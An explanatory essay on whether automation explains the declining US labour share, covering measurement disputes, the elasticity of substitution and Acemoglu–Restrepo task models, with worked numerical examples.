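# Whether automation can explain the falling labour share

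## The fall in the labour share and the concepts needed to explain it

The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software) and of firms, as rent, interest and profit. For much of the twentieth century, economists thought the labour share was roughly constant. John Maynard Keynes remarked on its stability in 1939, and Nicholas Kaldor included it in his 1961 list of "stylized facts" about economic growth. The share has fallen in the United States since about 2000, and measured shares have fallen in many other countries.

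A leading explanation is that machines and foreign workers have taken over tasks that domestic workers used to do. There are many others, including the market power of large firms and the weakening of trade unions. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) counted more than 12,000 books and papers from one decade that mention the decline. The estimated effects of the proposed causes add up to several times the actual fall, and Grossman and Oberfield conclude that economists still lack a firm understanding of why it happened.

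### The American record

The usual figure for the US labour share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and covers the nonfarm business sector. It is labour compensation divided by the sector's value added. Labour compensation consists of wages and salaries, benefits, employers' payroll taxes, and an estimate of what self-employed owners earn for their own work. Value added is the value of the sector's output minus the materials and services that firms buy from one another.

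After the Second World War, the US labour share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent until it began to fall in 2001, according to a November 2026 speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the share peaked at 66.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 per cent, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives as the lowest level since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* compares this with 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000, which would make a fall of eleven points, though the older figure comes from a 2017 edition of the data. Most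 of the drop had happened by the early 2010s, well before the AI boom that news coverage in 2026 tended to mention alongside it.

The labour share fell again in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows it falling from 94.4 to 93.7 on an index with 2017 at 100, a loss of about a third of a percentage point in three months. The agency puts the decline over the year at 1.6 per cent. Subtracting the quarterly loss from 52.8 would give the wrong level, because the agency has also revised the earlier quarters. The revisions are big enough to change the order of those quarters. Fortune (2026) reported 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, and Phillips has 53.7 for the first quarter of 2026, but in the November data the later quarter is slightly higher.

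This number covers only the nonfarm business sector, which accounted for about 76 per cent of GDP in 2025, though reporters often call it labour's share of GDP (as Fortune and Popular Information do) or of national income. The series leaves out government, nonprofit institutions, farms and households, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Across the whole economy, employee compensation was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That ratio includes government salaries and excludes the earnings of the self-employed, so the difference between 52.8 and 49.6 per cent reflects a change of definition rather than a three-point fall in one quarter.

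The labour share can fall while pay rises, as long as pay grows more slowly than the value of what an hour of work produces. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in the US business sector rose by 20 per cent, while hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 9.5 per cent, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in September 2026.

A single quarter's change in the labour share is weak evidence about automation. The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the second quarter of 2026, unit labour costs in the business sector rose at an annual rate of 1.2 per cent and output prices at 7.4 per cent. The share fell to a record low because prices rose faster than labour costs, which can happen without any firm installing a new machine. Automation affects the share over years, so the evidence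 for or against it has to come from the longer decline.

### How much of the fall depends on measurement

The size of that longer decline is disputed. Grossman and Oberfield compare three US series that end around 2021. The nonfarm business share had fallen by about eight percentage points from its mid-century peak, with a sharp drop after 2000. Among nonfinancial corporations, the share fell by six to seven points between the 1980s and the 2010s, whether measured against gross value added or against net value added, which deducts depreciation (the value that capital loses each year through wear and obsolescence). The gross share was fairly flat until 2000 and then dropped below its historical range, whereas the net share had risen between 1940 and 1980, so its recent level has precedents.

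Depreciation matters here because firms have shifted towards capital that loses its value quickly, such as computers, which last a few years rather than the decades a building lasts. If value added is 100, wages are 60 and depreciation is 10, the labour share is 60 per cent of gross value added and 66.7 per cent of value added net of depreciation. If wages then fall to 57 and depreciation rises to 15 while gross value added stays at 100, the gross share falls by three points but the net share rises slightly, to 67.1 per cent.

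Real data look somewhat like this, though researchers disagree about how much. According to Grossman and Oberfield, Benjamin Bridgman (2018) found that the US gross share was at an all-time low while the net share was still within its historical range, and that in some other advanced economies the net share had not fallen at all. Matthew Rognlie (2015) got a similar result for US nonfinancial corporations. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014), by contrast, found both shares trending down since 1975. The net share is the better guide to how workers are doing relative to owners, because nobody can spend the income that covers depreciation without running down the capital stock. The gross share is more suitable for a theory of automation, because a firm choosing between a worker and a machine has to cover the machine's wear as well as the interest on it.

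The measured labour share also depends on how the national accounts treat software. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US accounts, used to treat software and other intellectual property as materials that firms use up in production. It now treats them as investment. Take a firm that produces output worth 100, pays wages of 60 and buys software for 10. Under the old rule, its value added is 90 and its labour share 66.7 per cent. Under the new rule, value added is 100 and the labour share 60 per cent, although the firm's output and spending are the same. Because spending on intellectual property has grown relative to GDP, the gap between the two methods has widened, and the new method shows a steeper decline. Koh and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the series under the old rule and found a recent labour share that was low but well inside the range of the past century. Andrew Atkeson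 (2020) reached a similar conclusion by counting as capital income only corporate taxes and what corporations pay out to investors.

But the old rule of deducting software as a material may not be right. If much recent automation takes the form of software, the rule makes the accounts omit part of the capital income that an automation theory is meant to explain.

Self-employment also makes the labour share hard to measure. A plumber with a van earns both pay for work and a return on equipment, and no one observes the split. The BLS assumes that proprietors earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Elsby and colleagues (2013) traced roughly a third of the apparent US decline to this assumption together with a fall in the self-employed share of hours worked. The treatment of self-employment can also distort comparisons between countries. Researchers who counted only employees' pay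 found lower labour shares in poor countries, where more people work for themselves. When Douglas Gollin (2002) adjusted for self-employment, the pattern disappeared.

Many researchers try to avoid the problem by studying only corporations. This is only a partial solution, because the owner of an incorporated business can often choose, with taxes in mind, whether to take income as salary or as profit. US tax changes have favoured profit. They have also encouraged firms with high labour shares to leave the corporate sector and become partnerships. Smith and colleagues (2021) estimate that relabelling salary as profit by itself lowered the corporate labour share by 1.6 percentage points. In 2019 Smith and colleagues had argued that up to three quarters of the profit of "pass-through" businesses, whose owners pay tax on it as personal income, is really labour income, since it drops steeply when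 an owner retires or dies early. Anmol Bhandari and Ellen McGrattan (2021) instead interpret it as a return on the value that owners have built up in a business through past effort. The accounts also record some pay in company shares as capital income, and record the rest as labour income only once employees can and do cash it in.

Housing matters mostly for comparisons between countries. National accounts credit homeowners with an imputed rent, which counts as capital income although most homeowners are workers. The BLS series and the US corporate series both exclude it. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) point out that corporate data in other countries sometimes include it. Where they do, rising rents can make the labour share appear to fall.

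That objection applies to the best-known international finding, Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate that the global labour share has fallen by roughly five percentage points since 1975. Grossman and Oberfield call the conclusion controversial. The evidence for a fall in the US is stronger. The adjustments overlap, so one can't add them up and subtract the total, and even the researchers who found the US share within its historical range found it low. Most of this work also predates the latest decline. Since 2017 the nonfarm business share has fallen by more than six per cent, or about three and a half percentage points, so the adjusted share may no longer be within its historical range.

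### The rental rate, the return on capital and the capital share

If workers receive less of each dollar of income, someone else receives more. Calling this a rise in "the return to capital" is ambiguous, because that phrase can mean at least three things, which need not rise or fall together.

The rental rate, R, is the cost of using a unit of capital for a period. Firms that own their machines bear this cost too, although they pay no rent. Suppose a machine costs 1,000 and loses 10 per cent of its value to wear each year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Using the machine for a year then costs 50 in interest and 100 in wear, or 150 in total. If buyers also expect the price of such machines to fall by 3 per cent over the year, this adds 30 and the rental rate is 180.

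The return on capital is capital income after depreciation, divided by the value of the capital stock. In the simple case without the price drop, it is 50 over 1,000, or 5 per cent. The capital share is the fraction of total income that pays for the use of capital. It equals the rental rate times the quantity of capital, divided by total income.

If the machine's price halves to 500, with the interest rate and the rate of wear unchanged, the rental rate also halves, to 75. The return on capital is still 5 per cent, since owners now earn 25 after wear on an asset worth 500. The capital share could rise or fall, depending on how many more machines firms use.

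The capital share equals one minus the labour share only if firms earn no pure profit, which is income beyond the cost of their inputs. Consider a firm with value added of 100, wages of 60 and capital worth 200. If using capital costs 15 per cent of its value per year, as above, the firm's capital costs 30. The remaining 10 is pure profit, which the firm might earn by charging a markup over the cost of making one more unit. The labour share is 60 per cent, the capital share 30 per cent and the profit share 10 per cent. A statistician who counts everything except wages as capital income will subtract depreciation of 20 from 40 and report a return on capital of 10 per cent, when the true return is 5 per cent.

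Nobody observes the rental cost of capital directly, so it has to be estimated. Karabarbounis and Neiman use the term factorless income for what remains after subtracting wages and the estimated payment for capital, and this remainder could be profit or error. The same ambiguity affects current figures. According to Phillips, Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, finds that the rate of return on capital in US nonfinancial corporations has been high by historical standards since the pandemic, but this measured return can include pure profit.

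### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how many more machines firms use when machines get cheaper. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when the ratio of the wage to the rental rate changes by one per cent.

Suppose an economy employs 60 workers and 40 machines, each costing 1 per period, so that labour receives 60 per cent of income and capital 40 per cent. There is no pure profit. The rental rate of a machine then falls by 10 per cent relative to the wage. With income in units of the wage, and still 60 workers, the outcome depends on σ:

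| σ | Machines in use | Capital income | Labour income | Capital share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 60 | 38.7% |
| 1 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 60 | 40.0% |
| 1.5 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 60 | 41.3% |

Firms use more machines in every row, but each machine now earns less. Capital's share of income rises only if the increase in quantity outweighs the fall in price, and that happens only when σ is above one. For small changes the rule is:

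% change in (capital income ÷ labour income) ≈ (σ − 1) × % change in (wage ÷ rental rate)

Capital and labour are gross substitutes if σ is above one and gross complements if it is below one. Even when they are gross complements, firms replace some labour with capital per unit of output as capital gets cheaper, but not enough to keep capital's share from falling. If σ is exactly one, price changes don't affect the shares. The Cobb–Douglas production function has this property, and Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas proposed it in 1928 partly because it matched the constant shares of their time.

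The rule also works in the other direction. Capital deepening, a rise in capital per worker, makes capital less scarce, so its rental rate falls relative to the wage by 1/σ per cent for each one per cent of deepening. If σ is 0.5, one per cent more capital per worker lowers the relative rental rate by two per cent, so capital income falls relative to labour income. If σ is 2, the relative rental rate falls by only half a per cent, so capital income rises relative to labour income.

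So cheap or abundant capital lowers the labour share only if σ is above one. Karabarbounis and Neiman explain the global decline by the falling price of investment goods, and they estimate that σ is high enough for this to have reduced the labour share. Automation is different because it makes a machine able to do a job that only a person could do before. Firms may then use fewer workers for the same output even if no existing machine has become cheaper.

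## How a task model makes automation lower the labour share

To make a car, a firm has to design it, buy parts, weld and paint the body, and sell the result. A task model treats all production as a set of tasks like these. Firms give each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. Automation means moving tasks from labour to capital.

The idea is older than the debate about the labour share. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces it to a 1961 paper by David Champernowne, but later work mostly starts from Joseph Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). In Zeira's model, an invention lets firms use less labour and more capital, so they adopt it only where wages are high enough to make the machine cheaper. Zeira used this to explain why only some countries mechanise and why the productivity gaps between countries are so large. The model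 also implied that the labour share would eventually fall to zero, which Nakamura and Zeira consider a shortcoming.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned the idea into the standard account of automation and the labour share. In 2018 they added new tasks for labour, which can keep the share from falling, and in 2022 they extended the model to many groups of workers with different skills. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews this line of research. The version below simplifies the model in *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018).

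### Building the model

The model places tasks on a line from 0 to 1. Machines can do the tasks up to a point I, and only people can do the rest, so if I is 0.4, machines can do 40 per cent of tasks. In one period a worker produces one unit of any task, and a machine produces one unit of any automated task. Machines and workers are therefore perfect substitutes within an automated task, though not in production as a whole. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends the assumption of perfect substitution within a task with the example of a welding robot, which can fully replace a person at welding car parts.

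Let W be the wage and R the rental rate of a machine. As long as R is below W, firms use machines in every task that machines can do.

The tasks then combine into output. The task elasticity, λ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If λ is zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, and no amount of extra painting makes up for a missing weld. If λ is above one, firms spend a larger part of their budget on a task when it gets cheaper. Writing y(x) for the amount of task x, output is:

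Y = [ ∫ y(x)^((λ−1)/λ) dx ]^(λ/(λ−1)), with x running from 0 to 1

All automated tasks cost the same, so firms spread their capital K evenly over them, and each gets K/I. In the same way, each remaining task gets L/(1−I) of the labour L. Putting these amounts into the formula gives:

Y = [ I^(1/λ) · K^((λ−1)/λ) + (1−I)^(1/λ) · L^((λ−1)/λ) ]^(λ/(λ−1))

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function. The ordinary version holds the weights on capital and labour fixed, so technology can only make capital or labour more productive. Here the weights depend on I, and automation shifts weight from labour to capital. In this simple model, λ is also the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. If firms can switch tasks between workers and machines when wages change, σ is higher than λ.

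A modeller could get a similar result by changing the weights in an ordinary CES function by hand. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that nobody would know in advance which weights to change, or by how much. In the task model, the tasks that the new machines can do determine how the weights change.

### The capital share

Under perfect competition the price of a task equals its cost, which is R for an automated task and W for any other. Set the price of the final good to one, so that R and W are in units of output. With CES demand, the fraction of income that goes to a task with price p is p^(1−λ). Adding up over the automated tasks and over the others gives:

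capital share = I · R^(1−λ)

labour share = (1−I) · W^(1−λ)

The capital and labour shares sum to one, so I and R determine the wage. At a given rental rate R, the capital share rises in proportion to I, whatever the value of λ. λ matters only for the effect of a change in R.

Holding R fixed makes sense over the long run, if savers or foreign lenders supply as much capital as firms want at a going rate. Over a shorter period it's more natural to hold the amount of capital fixed and let its rental rate adjust. The production function then gives:

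capital income ÷ labour income = (I/(1−I))^(1/λ) · (K/L)^((λ−1)/λ)

The first factor rises with I at every λ, so the labour share falls in this case too. The second factor contains the effect of capital deepening, whose direction depends on whether λ is above one.

Suppose that λ is 0.5, that automation raises I from 0.4 to 0.5, and that firms can get any amount of capital at a fixed rental rate:

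| Rental rate | Labour share before | Labour share after | Change in the wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 60% | 50% | none |
| 0.81 | 64% | 55% | +6.3% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 75% | +26.6% |

In the first row, a machine costs 1, the same as the wage of the worker it replaces, so automation lowers the labour share by ten points without raising productivity. In the last row, machines are very cheap, so the newly automated tasks take up little of the budget and the labour share drops by only five points.

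These formulas assume perfect competition, so there is no pure profit. The model also has only one sector, so customers can't move their spending between industries that use a lot of labour and those that use little.

The assumption that machines are equally good at every automated task matters less. If their productivity varies, I in the capital share becomes a sum over the automated tasks, weighted according to how productive capital is in each. Automating more tasks still increases this sum. If λ is one, the weights drop out and the labour share is 1 − I. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) sets λ to one in its main analysis, and an appendix covers the general case, where the labour share also depends on the wage and the cost of capital.

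### The displacement effect and the task-price effect

Firms don't all automate at once, and much of the evidence compares firms or industries that have automated with others that haven't. Restrepo derives a formula for this comparison, which holds wages and total output in the economy fixed. With only one kind of worker it becomes:

% change in labour share ≈ −d + (1 − λ) · s · d · π

Here d is the percentage of labour's tasks that the firm automates, s is the labour share before it does so, and π is the cost saving on each automated task. The first term is the displacement effect, the fall in the labour share caused by moving tasks from labour to capital. The second is the task-price effect, which occurs because automated tasks become cheaper. If λ is below one, the firm spends a smaller part of its budget on these tasks, which raises the labour share. If λ is above one, it spends a larger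 part on them, and the labour share falls further.

Suppose a firm has costs of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to capital. It then buys a machine that does for 3 the tasks it used to pay workers 6 to do. If λ is zero, the firm still needs the same amount of every task, so its costs fall to 97 and its wage bill to 54. The labour share falls from 60 to 55.7 per cent. Displacement alone would have lowered it to 54 per cent, but the task-price effect adds back 1.7 points.

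The task-price effect can never fully offset the loss. Even if the machine were free, costs would fall only to 94 and the labour share would be 57.4 per cent. The wage bill falls by 6 out of 60, or a tenth, while total costs can fall by at most 6 out of 100. The labour share is lower when λ is higher, at 54 per cent if λ is one and 50.9 per cent if λ is two.

If c is the cost of doing the task by hand divided by the cost of doing it by machine, Restrepo's cost saving π satisfies (1 − λ) · π = 1 − c^(λ−1). Firms automate only when c is above one. When λ is below one, the right-hand side is therefore between zero and one, and multiplying it by s makes it smaller still, so the second term is smaller than d. When λ is one or more, the second term is zero or negative.

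The formula also shows why a firm's sales per worker are a poor guide to its productivity. In this model, where firms buy nothing from one another, sales per worker equal the wage divided by the labour share. If two firms pay the same wage, the one with the lower labour share therefore has higher sales per worker. As Restrepo notes, that firm uses more capital or skill, but it need not be more efficient.

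Automation can affect the labour share differently in the whole economy than in one firm, because it can also change the general level of wages and move activity between firms and industries. The effect of the wage change on the labour share depends on σ. Restrepo finds that with many sectors it is harder to tell whether the total effect is positive or negative, but expects the additional effects to be small. In earlier work, Restrepo and Acemoglu estimated that automation had raised US wages by about 6 per cent since 1980 and had done little to change the mix of industries.

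### Why wages can rise while the labour share falls

The wage equals output per worker times the labour share. In the second row of the table, the labour share falls by 14 per cent, from 64 to 55, but output per worker rises by 24 per cent, so the wage rises. This gain in output is the productivity effect. Its size depends on the difference in cost between doing the automated tasks by hand and by machine, as Acemoglu and Restrepo show in *Automation and New Tasks* (2018).

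If that difference is small, the productivity effect is small, but the workers still lose the tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, where the machine is just good enough for firms to adopt it. MIT's Sloan business school gives self-checkout kiosks and automated telephone customer service as examples. The firm above would save only 0.1 if its machine cost 5.9 rather than 3, yet its labour share would fall to about 54 per cent. So mediocre technologies are the most likely to hurt workers, although popular discussion tends to worry about highly capable ones.

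Whether automation can lower the average wage outright depends on the supply of capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo work through a case with a fixed amount of capital, a λ of 0.7, and workers and machines that are equally productive in every task. The wage falls in this case if the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, and they put the US figure at about 3.

If capital is available at a fixed rental rate, automation can't lower the average wage. Automation lowers the cost of production, competition makes firms pass the saving on, and since owners of capital get the same rental rate as before, the gain has to go to workers. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that this result also needs competitive markets and constant returns to scale. It applies only to the average wage. If automation takes over one group's tasks and saves little money, that group's wage drops even when capital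 is plentiful.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a lower labour share has in practice raised wages. In their model, each level of capital per hour worked has a labour share at which wages are highest. They estimate that the actual share was above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and that the decline in the US share accounts for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

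This estimate looks fragile because its formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, whose value depends on the unit used to measure capital. In the simple case where σ is one, measuring capital in millions of dollars rather than dollars makes the logarithm negative, and the same economy then appears to have a labour share that is too low. In the task model, the gain from automating a task depends on how much more cheaply a machine does it, which capital per hour does not measure.

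### Better machines and better workers

Most earlier models had no separate place for automation. They represented new technology as something that makes capital or labour more productive, as if there were more of it. With fixed amounts of capital and labour, the effects of a one per cent improvement are, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo:

more productive capital: % change in labour share = capital share × (1/σ − 1)

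more productive labour: % change in labour share = capital share × (1 − 1/σ)

Suppose the capital share is 0.4 and σ is 0.5. If capital becomes 10 per cent more productive, the labour share rises from 60 to about 62.4 per cent of income. If labour becomes 10 per cent more productive, the labour share falls by the same amount. Both results reverse if σ is above one. So a researcher who models robots as ordinary capital of higher quality will conclude that they raise the labour share whenever σ is below one.

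These improvements differ from automation because they affect tasks that machines already do, so no worker loses a task. Restrepo's examples are a factory that replaces a steam engine with an electric motor, or a slow crane with a faster one. The "before" column of the table shows the effect of cheaper machines alone. With I fixed at 0.4, the labour share rises from 60 to 80 per cent as the rental rate falls from 1 to 0.25.

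If the rental rate is fixed, making workers more productive does not change the labour share, because the capital share, I · R^(1−λ), contains neither the wage nor the productivity of workers. The whole gain goes to wages, but the workers who become more productive may not be the ones who benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill. If λ is below one, the price of drilling can fall by more than the amount of drilling rises, and most of the gain goes to workers who do other tasks.

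In practice, one technology can fit more than one category. Computers let firms automate clerical work, improved machines that firms already had, and created new jobs. So a fall in the price of computers, or a rise in spending on them, doesn't measure automation as the model defines it.

### The objection to the word "automation"

Grossman and Oberfield object to how economists use the word "automation". Some mean that firms have adopted a new kind of technology, while others mean only that firms use more machines. The second meaning is a problem because firms choose how many machines to use, so the cause to look for is whatever led them to use more, such as an invention, cheaper equipment or higher wages. Grossman and Oberfield add that even the choice of production method can be a response to something else.

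The task model partly meets this objection. In the model, I stands for what machines can do, not how many of them firms have. Because R is below W, firms automate every task they can, so only an invention moves the boundary between the tasks done by machines and those done by people.

But that follows from an assumption about costs that may not hold. Acemoglu and Restrepo also consider the case where machines can do some tasks, but so unproductively that workers are cheaper. Inventions that let machines do more tasks then have no effect, because firms don't yet use machines for all the tasks machines can do. The boundary between the tasks firms give to machines and those they give to workers moves when wages rise or machines improve, as in Zeira's model. Tasks at the boundary cost about the same by either method, so switching them to machines saves almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo reserve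 the word "automation" for inventions that extend the set of tasks machines can profitably do.

A count of robots includes both robots that firms bought because of an invention and robots they bought because labour had become expensive, which matters when interpreting the data. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that tax subsidies to capital can lead firms to automate too much, in which case the subsidy would be the first cause of the fall in the labour share. They also argue that capital accumulation, which Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) treats as a cause of the decline, may be a result of automation, because automation increases the demand for capital. If σ is below one, capital accumulation even softens the fall.

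Inventions are hard to separate from responses because most technological improvements leave no written record, as Grossman and Oberfield point out. Researchers often infer these improvements from changes in firms' demand for labour that prices can't explain. Falling trade costs or a shift in what people want to buy could also cause those changes.

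## When the account needs capital and labour to be gross substitutes

Most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below one. Economists often cite this as evidence against technological explanations of the falling labour share. Grossman and Oberfield, for example, point out that a fall in the rental rate of capital can lower the labour share only if σ is above one. But automation in the task model is not a fall in the rental rate.

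Part of the confusion comes from earlier models, in which σ does determine whether automation lowers the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that Larry Kotlikoff and Jeffrey Sachs (2012), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2015) and William Nordhaus (2015) modelled automation as making capital more productive or cheaper, and that James Bessen (2017) modelled it as technology that makes workers more productive.

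### Three causes of a higher capital share

Capital's share of income can rise because machines become able to do more tasks, because they become cheaper or better at tasks they already do, or because the economy accumulates more of them. These changes often happen together. The first lowers the labour share whether or not capital and labour are gross substitutes, but the other two lower it only if they are.

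In the simplest task model, the task elasticity λ equals σ, and the capital share is I · R^(1−λ), where I is the fraction of tasks that machines do and R is the rental rate. Suppose capital receives 35 per cent of income. If an invention raises I by a tenth and R stays the same, the capital share also rises by a tenth, to 38.5 per cent, whatever the value of λ.

Now suppose I stays the same and capital becomes 20 per cent cheaper. The capital share changes by a factor of 0.8^(1−λ), so it falls to 31.3 per cent if λ is 0.5 and rises to 39.1 per cent if λ is 1.5. Better machines have the same effect, because a machine that does 25 per cent more work for the same rent cuts the cost of each task by 20 per cent.

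Capital accumulation works through the rental rate as well. The table shows the capital share after each change, including a rise of 20 per cent in capital per worker:

| Change | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines do 10% more tasks, same rental rate | 38.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Capital is 20% cheaper, same tasks | 31.3% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| 20% more capital per worker, same tasks | 31.0% | 35.0% | 36.4% |

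If the capital stock is fixed instead of the rental rate, the labour share falls more when capital and labour are gross complements (λ below one) than when they are gross substitutes. Suppose a machine initially costs half as much as a worker. Raising I by a tenth then lifts the capital share from 35 to 43.3 per cent if λ is 0.5, but only to 37.1 per cent if λ is 1.5. The same machines have to cover more tasks, so their rental rate rises, which adds to capital's share when λ is below one.

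Automation also makes firms want more capital, so the capital stock can grow while the labour share falls, even if σ is below one. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a machine costs half as much as a worker, but firms can now rent capital at a constant rate. Raising I by a tenth then increases capital per worker by 22 per cent and the wage by 5 per cent, while the labour share falls from 65 to 61.5 per cent. An economist who assumed that machines were still doing the same tasks would infer from these figures that σ is about 4, when it is actually 0.5.

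### When cheaper capital leads firms to automate

So far I has depended only on what machines can do. If firms also switch tasks to machines when capital gets cheaper or wages rise, σ is larger than λ. Restrepo derives a formula for the difference. With one kind of worker it becomes:

σ = λ + m / (1 − θ)

Here θ is the labour share, and m is the percentage of labour's tasks that firms move to machines when the wage rises by one per cent relative to the rental rate. λ captures substitution between tasks, such as using more of an automated task and less of one that workers do. The rest of the formula captures how firms switch tasks from workers to machines.

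To see why m is divided by 1 − θ, suppose the labour share is 65 per cent and firms move 0.1 per cent of labour's tasks to machines. Demand for labour falls by 0.1 per cent. These tasks cost about the same whether workers or machines do them, so spending on capital rises by the amount that spending on labour falls. Because capital's share is only 35 per cent, that amount raises spending on capital by about 0.19 per cent. The ratio of capital to labour therefore rises by about 0.29 per cent, which is 0.1 divided by 0.35.

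If λ is 0.5, this gives a σ of 0.79. If firms instead move 0.2 per cent of labour's tasks for each one per cent rise in the relative wage, σ is 1.07. Capital and labour are then gross substitutes, even though the tasks are complements, so cheaper capital lowers the labour share.

The critics' condition therefore applies to some of what people call automation. When the price of all capital falls, the tasks that machines already do become cheaper, which raises the labour share if λ is below one. Firms also give machines more tasks, which lowers the labour share. Overall, it falls only if σ is above one.

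An invention that lets machines do a task for the first time can lower the labour share whether or not capital and labour are gross substitutes. Restrepo models it as a new kind of capital good, specific to that task, which firms previously couldn't buy at any price. The invention doesn't make already automated tasks cheaper. Because σ measures how firms respond to prices, we can't use it to infer what happens when machines become able to do more tasks. Restrepo uses this point to reconcile studies in which automation lowers the labour share with studies that find σ below one.

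Real technologies can combine these cases. A drop in the price of industrial robots makes existing robots cheaper to replace and makes robots worth buying for new tasks. If few firms used robots before, most of the effect comes from the new tasks, and the labour share can fall even though a general fall in the price of capital would have raised it.

### How higher wages change the result

If automation raises wages in the whole economy, the labour share changes again. Grossman and Oberfield derive an equation that separates this effect from the direct one. In words:

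% change in (labour income ÷ capital income) = direct shift + (σ − 1) × % change in (rental rate ÷ wage)

The direct shift is the change in labour's use relative to capital's that a new technology causes while wages and the rental rate stay the same. The other term is the response to the new prices. If savers supply capital at a constant rental rate, the whole price change is a change in the wage, and the equation becomes:

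% change in (labour income ÷ capital income) = direct shift + (1 − σ) × % change in wage

When the rental rate is constant, workers receive the whole gain from a new technology, so one that lowers the cost of production by one per cent raises the wage by 1/θ per cent. The higher wage raises the labour share if σ is below one, which offsets some of any direct shift away from labour, and lowers the labour share further if σ is above one.

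The offset can be complete. Suppose every worker becomes 10 per cent more productive, σ is 0.5 and the labour share is 65 per cent. At unchanged prices, firms need fewer workers for the same output, so labour income falls by about 5 per cent relative to capital income and the labour share falls to about 63.9 per cent. The wage then rises by 10 per cent, because each worker now does 10 per cent more, and this brings the labour share back to 65 per cent. If σ is 1.5, both effects have the opposite sign and still cancel.

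A technology is Harrod-neutral, a term named after Roy Harrod, if it leaves the shares of labour and capital unchanged when the return on capital is unchanged. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that this is equivalent to technology that makes only labour more productive. A Hicks-neutral technology, named after John Hicks, instead leaves the ratio of capital to labour unchanged at given prices. Grossman and Oberfield emphasise that researchers can detect departures from Hicks neutrality by comparing firms, but only departures from Harrod neutrality can change the aggregate labour share in the long run.

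Automation in the one-sector task model is such a departure. Let technology alone determine I and let the rental rate stay constant. For a small increase in I, the effects on labour income relative to capital income, per unit of I, are:

direct shift: −1 / [I(1 − I)]

wage response: 1 / [I(1 − I)] − 1 / (Iθ)

sum: −1 / (Iθ)

The sum follows from the formula for the capital share, 1 − θ = I · R^(1−λ). With R constant, an increase in I raises the capital share by (1 − θ)/I per unit of I. Dividing this by θ(1 − θ), and adding a minus sign because labour's share falls, gives the proportional change in the ratio of labour income to capital income, −1/(θI). Since I and θ are both positive, the sum is negative whatever the value of λ.

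Suppose that λ is 0.5, I is 0.4 and machines are so cheap that the labour share is 80 per cent. If I rises by one percentage point, the direct shift lowers labour income by 4.2 per cent relative to capital income. The wage response raises it by 1.0 per cent, so the net fall is about 3.1 per cent and the labour share drops by half a percentage point. If machines are more expensive and the labour share is 64 per cent, the wage response raises relative labour income by only 0.3 per cent. When λ is below one, the wage response undoes a fraction 1 − (1 − I)/θ of the direct shift, where θ is the labour share. Since θ can't exceed one, this fraction is always smaller than I, so when machines do 40 per cent of tasks, higher wages can undo at most 40 per cent of the direct shift.

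The cancellation fails because automation increases the capital firms use per unit of output. At a constant rental rate, the capital share can change only if this ratio changes. When workers become more productive, capital and output grow in the same proportion, so the share stays the same. In the task model, capital per unit of output is I · R^(−λ), which rises with I.

The result gets stronger if firms can also reassign tasks in response to wages, because higher wages then lead them to give more tasks to machines, which raises the capital share further. So with one industry, one kind of worker and a constant rental rate, automation lowers the labour share whether σ is above or below one. Whether the rental rate stays constant matters more for the account's prediction about the return on capital.

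### Differences between firms and industries

The one-sector result also assumes that every firm has access to the same machines. *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares* (Martinez, 2019) drops this assumption. Each firm owns machines that can do some fraction of the tasks needed to make a product, and workers do the rest. A firm can't replace workers with more machines of the same type, because each machine needs a fixed number of hours of labour. Firms differ in how automated their machines are, and a firm shuts down if it can't cover the wage.

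Martinez adds up the output of all these firms and gets a CES production function for the whole economy, in which capital and labour are gross complements. Its weights depend on how automated each firm is. If the most automated firms automate further, capital's weight rises and the labour share falls. Accumulating more capital of the existing types would raise the labour share instead.

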